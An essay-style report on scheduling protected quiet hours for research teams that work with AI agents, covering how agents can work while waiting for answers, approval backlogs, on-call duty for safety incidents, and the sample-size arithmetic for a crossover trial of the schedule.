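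The check at 10.30 is a compromise. An agent that needs help every two hours on average works for 70 per cent of a three-hour morning if the researcher checks it halfway through, compared with 52 per cent if nobody does. But the check splits the morning into two blocks of just under 90 minutes, which may be too short for conceptual work, though they are often long enough to study a set of results.

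### Letting the agents wait

A team that keeps quiet hours has to accept that its agents will sometimes sit idle. This already happens at Anthropic, where waiting for a person took up 80 per cent of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*; reported in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what agents produce. But Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that they don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. For a research team, it often doesn't. If a project can't continue until somebody works out what a result means, leaving three agents idle does it almost no harm.

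Agents also lose less time if they have other work to do while they wait. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person. Suppose that only the person can answer an agent's question, that the person is available in any given period with probability a, and that the agent has x periods of work that don't depend on the answer. An agent that asks immediately and keeps working then finishes after an average of

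x + (1 − a)^x / a

periods, where the second term is the time lost. Take half-hour periods and a person who is available in a quarter of them. An agent with no other work loses two hours on average. One with two hours of other work loses 38 minutes, and one with four hours loses 12. Researchers should therefore tell agents to ask early, record the question and carry on with everything else. They can also answer the likeliest questions in advance, as some of Long and colleagues' participants did by giving each agent the relevant files, constraints and criteria for success before it started.

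Set times for checking also spare people from having to choose between watching an agent and switching to other work. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents every day. The interviewees felt they were wasting time when they watched an agent, and they lost concentration when they switched to something else, partly because a task could take five seconds or an hour.

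The main risk comes at noon, when the researcher returns to a backlog of requests. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. A researcher with ten requests to clear before lunch is unlikely to be more careful. Teams should therefore restrict unattended agents to actions that people can undo. Grouping requests can also delay an urgent decision (*Calm Agent*, 2026). To reduce that risk, teams could give each agent a small allowance of interruptions, like the per-task budgets in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), reserved for cases where waiting could do damage.

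### A newcomer with twelve weeks

Someone on a 12-week programme may need a mentor more than solitude. They can keep the three shared quiet mornings but should add no more protected blocks until their project is settled, perhaps in the fifth week. The weekly hour with a mentor would probably work better as two half-hours on different days.

Suppose a newcomer takes eight wrong turns at random moments in 60 working days, and only the mentor notices them. With one meeting a week, each wrong turn lasts two and a half working days on average, so the eight take up 20 days. With two evenly spaced meetings a week, the wrong turns take up ten days. The mentor spends no more time in total but has one more interruption a week, so both meetings should fall outside the mentor's own protected blocks.

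This calculation favours contact too strongly if newcomers learn from wrong turns, or if a mentor dismisses good ideas that look wrong at first. A newcomer to conceptual work could therefore spend one morning a week on one question that the mentor doesn't review until the end of the programme.

### Who bears the cost

Colleagues will wait longer for answers. In a 40-hour week with nine quiet hours, about 22 per cent of questions arise during quiet time if they come at random. Colleagues wait an hour and a half on average for answers to those questions, which adds about 20 minutes to the average wait across all questions. For the conceptual researcher with 18 protected hours, the added wait is about 40 minutes.

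An average can hide a serious delay for somebody who can't continue without an answer. One of Perlow's engineers saved up questions for a busy acquaintance in another division, and the project's leader objected that the team couldn't wait that long. People can prevent some delays by asking the afternoon before. If one person has knowledge that everybody needs, the organisation should get it written down before protecting that person's mornings.

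The rota could also leave the work to whoever is least able to refuse it. USENIX (2016), a computing association, published an account by engineers who had burned out the newest members of their team by giving them the dullest requests. Spreading requests across everybody disrupted the whole team, so the engineers created a dedicated rotation. If a research group of ten changes the person on duty daily, each member gives up one day in ten. Senior researchers should take their turns, and managers should not expect the person on duty to make progress on projects.

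Promotion reviews should also count days on duty and useful criticism of colleagues' work. The top-ranked of the 12 engineers Perlow studied closely had a reputation among colleagues as a poor team player. A manager at the same company told another engineer, whose expertise everyone needed, to help people "on your own time". Under such incentives, protected time would reward those who never answer questions.

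### Safety work that can't wait

Quiet mornings don't suit people whose safety work needs a response within minutes, for example when a deployed model starts causing harm. Google's *Being On-Call* describes response times of minutes for the most critical systems and tens of minutes for others, with a backup person on many teams. A laboratory could copy this on-call system and exempt people from quiet hours while they are on call.

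Everyone else needs only a phone that rings when the duty person decides to interrupt them. If a researcher gets one such call every 40 working hours on average, a three-hour block has a 93 per cent chance of passing without one. If people start using the phone for ordinary questions and calls come every four hours on average, the chance falls to 47 per cent. The duty person should therefore log each call, and the group should review the log every month and agree which calls could have waited.

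A model's release deadline is harder to classify because it feels urgent, but people usually know about it weeks ahead. A team can suspend quiet hours for the final week, as long as it sets a date to resume them.

### Freedom and accountability

A manager may reasonably worry that 18 hours without contact will produce nothing. The weekly page is a compromise, meant to reveal drift without requiring results from every block, which would bring back the audience that protected time is meant to remove. The page goes to a colleague with no say over pay or promotion, and it can consist of a failed argument. The manager reviews the overall direction every three or six months, with help from someone who understands the problem.

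Perlow's trial offers some reassurance, since the software manager, at first one of the strongest sceptics, later described learning to define a task and then give engineers time to do it without constant inspection. But quiet hours didn't last there without an incentive to respect them. Perlow and Porter (2009), who required consultants to take a scheduled night off each week, recommend a strict mechanism, frequent discussion of what is working, and support from senior leaders. Nights off differ from protected thinking time, but both depend on colleagues keeping to a rule when work is busy.

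Solitary work may look especially suspicious in an office full of agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that, according to Anthropic's report, private work in unlogged meetings and direct messages is discouraged. Leaders who want people to think with pen and paper will probably have to say so and do it themselves.

### A trial in alternating fortnights

An organisation could test the schedule by comparing each person's protected fortnights with their ordinary ones, tossing a coin to decide which comes first in each pair. Medical researchers call this a crossover trial. It needs fewer people than a trial with separate groups, because differences in ability between people largely cancel out. Everyone also gets protected time, which helps recruitment, as *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease* observes about patients who want the active treatment.

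Each coin toss should set the schedule for a whole team. If each person had a separate toss, about half of a researcher's colleagues would be unavailable at any time, in both kinds of fortnight. The harm from slow answers would then be the same in both, so comparing them would not reveal it. The trial would show how a person benefits from being protected, but not the effect of protecting everybody at once.

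At the end of each fortnight, every participant writes two pages on their best idea or result. Outside researchers score the pages without knowing the author, date or condition, after an assistant has removed any mention of the schedule. The average score is the main outcome, and the organisers register it publicly before the first fortnight. They also record:

- interruptions on randomly chosen days, to check that protected fortnights really were quieter
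- how long colleagues waited for answers
- hours worked, since people might simply work longer
- stress and self-rated productivity, which can't be blind because participants know their schedule

### How many people it needs

With two separate groups, an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5 per cent significance level requires about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each group. For d = 0.29, the average incubation effect, that is 187 people per group, or 374 in all. Nobody knows whether protected time has an effect of that size on research, so it serves only as a yardstick.

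Lakens (2016) gives the conversion for a trial in which each person experiences both conditions:

people needed = total for two groups × (1 − ρ) / 2

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions. If ρ is 0.7, the trial needs 374 × 0.3 / 2, or about 56 people. It needs about 94 if ρ is 0.5 and 131 if ρ is 0.3. If the true effect is half as large as assumed, all these numbers quadruple.

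The trial needs 56 people if they respond independently. If they work in groups of five and teammates' benefits correlate at 0.1, it needs 40 per cent more, or about 79. MATS had 63 scholars in the winter of 2023–24, which would be enough only if responses were independent. AFFINE's 30 participants would be too few in either case.

A 12-week programme has room for three pairs of fortnights. If everyone benefits equally, averaging over three pairs cuts the number of participants needed to a third. If the benefit varies between people, the reduction is smaller, because extra fortnights don't make the participants more typical of researchers in general.

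### Noisy ratings

Disagreement between raters is a bigger problem than the number of fortnights. Before discussion, the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed on the better proposal only 53 per cent of the time, which implies a correlation between raters of about 0.09 if scores follow a normal distribution. If d = 0.29 is the effect on the pages' true quality, and that quality correlates at 0.7 between fortnights, a trial with one such rater and one pair of fortnights would need about 1,850 people.

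The 68 per cent agreement after discussion implies a correlation of about 0.54, though only for confident judgements. A rater with that reliability makes errors roughly as large as the real differences in quality. The trial would need about 243 people with one such rater per page, or about 103 if four raters' scores were averaged. So raters should discuss the pages in pairs, and at least four different pairs should score each page.

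The trial needs about 60 people if it uses three pairs of fortnights, four ratings per page and teams of five as before, and if the benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single cohort the size of MATS's would be just large enough if nobody dropped out. Detecting an effect half as large would take about 240 people, or four such cohorts.

### Carry-over and slow ideas

Carry-over occurs when one condition affects the next. A researcher might have an idea in a protected fortnight and develop it in the ordinary one that follows. If a third of the benefit carries over, a trial with one pair of fortnights would measure an effect a sixth smaller, because half the participants have the protected fortnight first. The trial would then need about 81 people instead of 56. Habits can carry over too. Perlow's engineers began to postpone interruptions even outside quiet hours,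 and a similar habit in this trial would make the ordinary fortnights more like the protected ones.

A backlog can instead make protection look better than it is. If people move their meetings and chores into ordinary fortnights, those fortnights become worse than they were before the trial. Organisers should record meeting hours for a month beforehand and compare them with meeting hours in the ordinary fortnights.

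Medical trials often leave a gap between conditions so that the effects of the first can wear off. Five one-week gaps would take up almost half of a 12-week programme. To save that time, participants could date their ideas and submit only those that began in the current fortnight, though they may misremember when an idea began. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a checklist for trials that assign whole groups, includes any such gap and how researchers considered carry-over between conditions among the details to report.

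Ideas that take months to judge need a longer follow-up. Raters could score the same pages again after six and twelve months, when some ideas will have produced results and others will have failed. The organisers would credit each idea to the fortnight in which it first appeared. This wouldn't help with ideas that take four months of protected mornings to develop, since nobody in an alternating trial gets that much time without interruption.

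To test that, a programme would have to randomly assign each person to one schedule for an entire six-month extension. It would again need two separate groups, with at least 374 people in total. If three quarters of each 63-person cohort continue into the extension, reaching that total would take about eight cohorts, or four years at two cohorts a year. Several programmes could finish sooner by running the same trial together.
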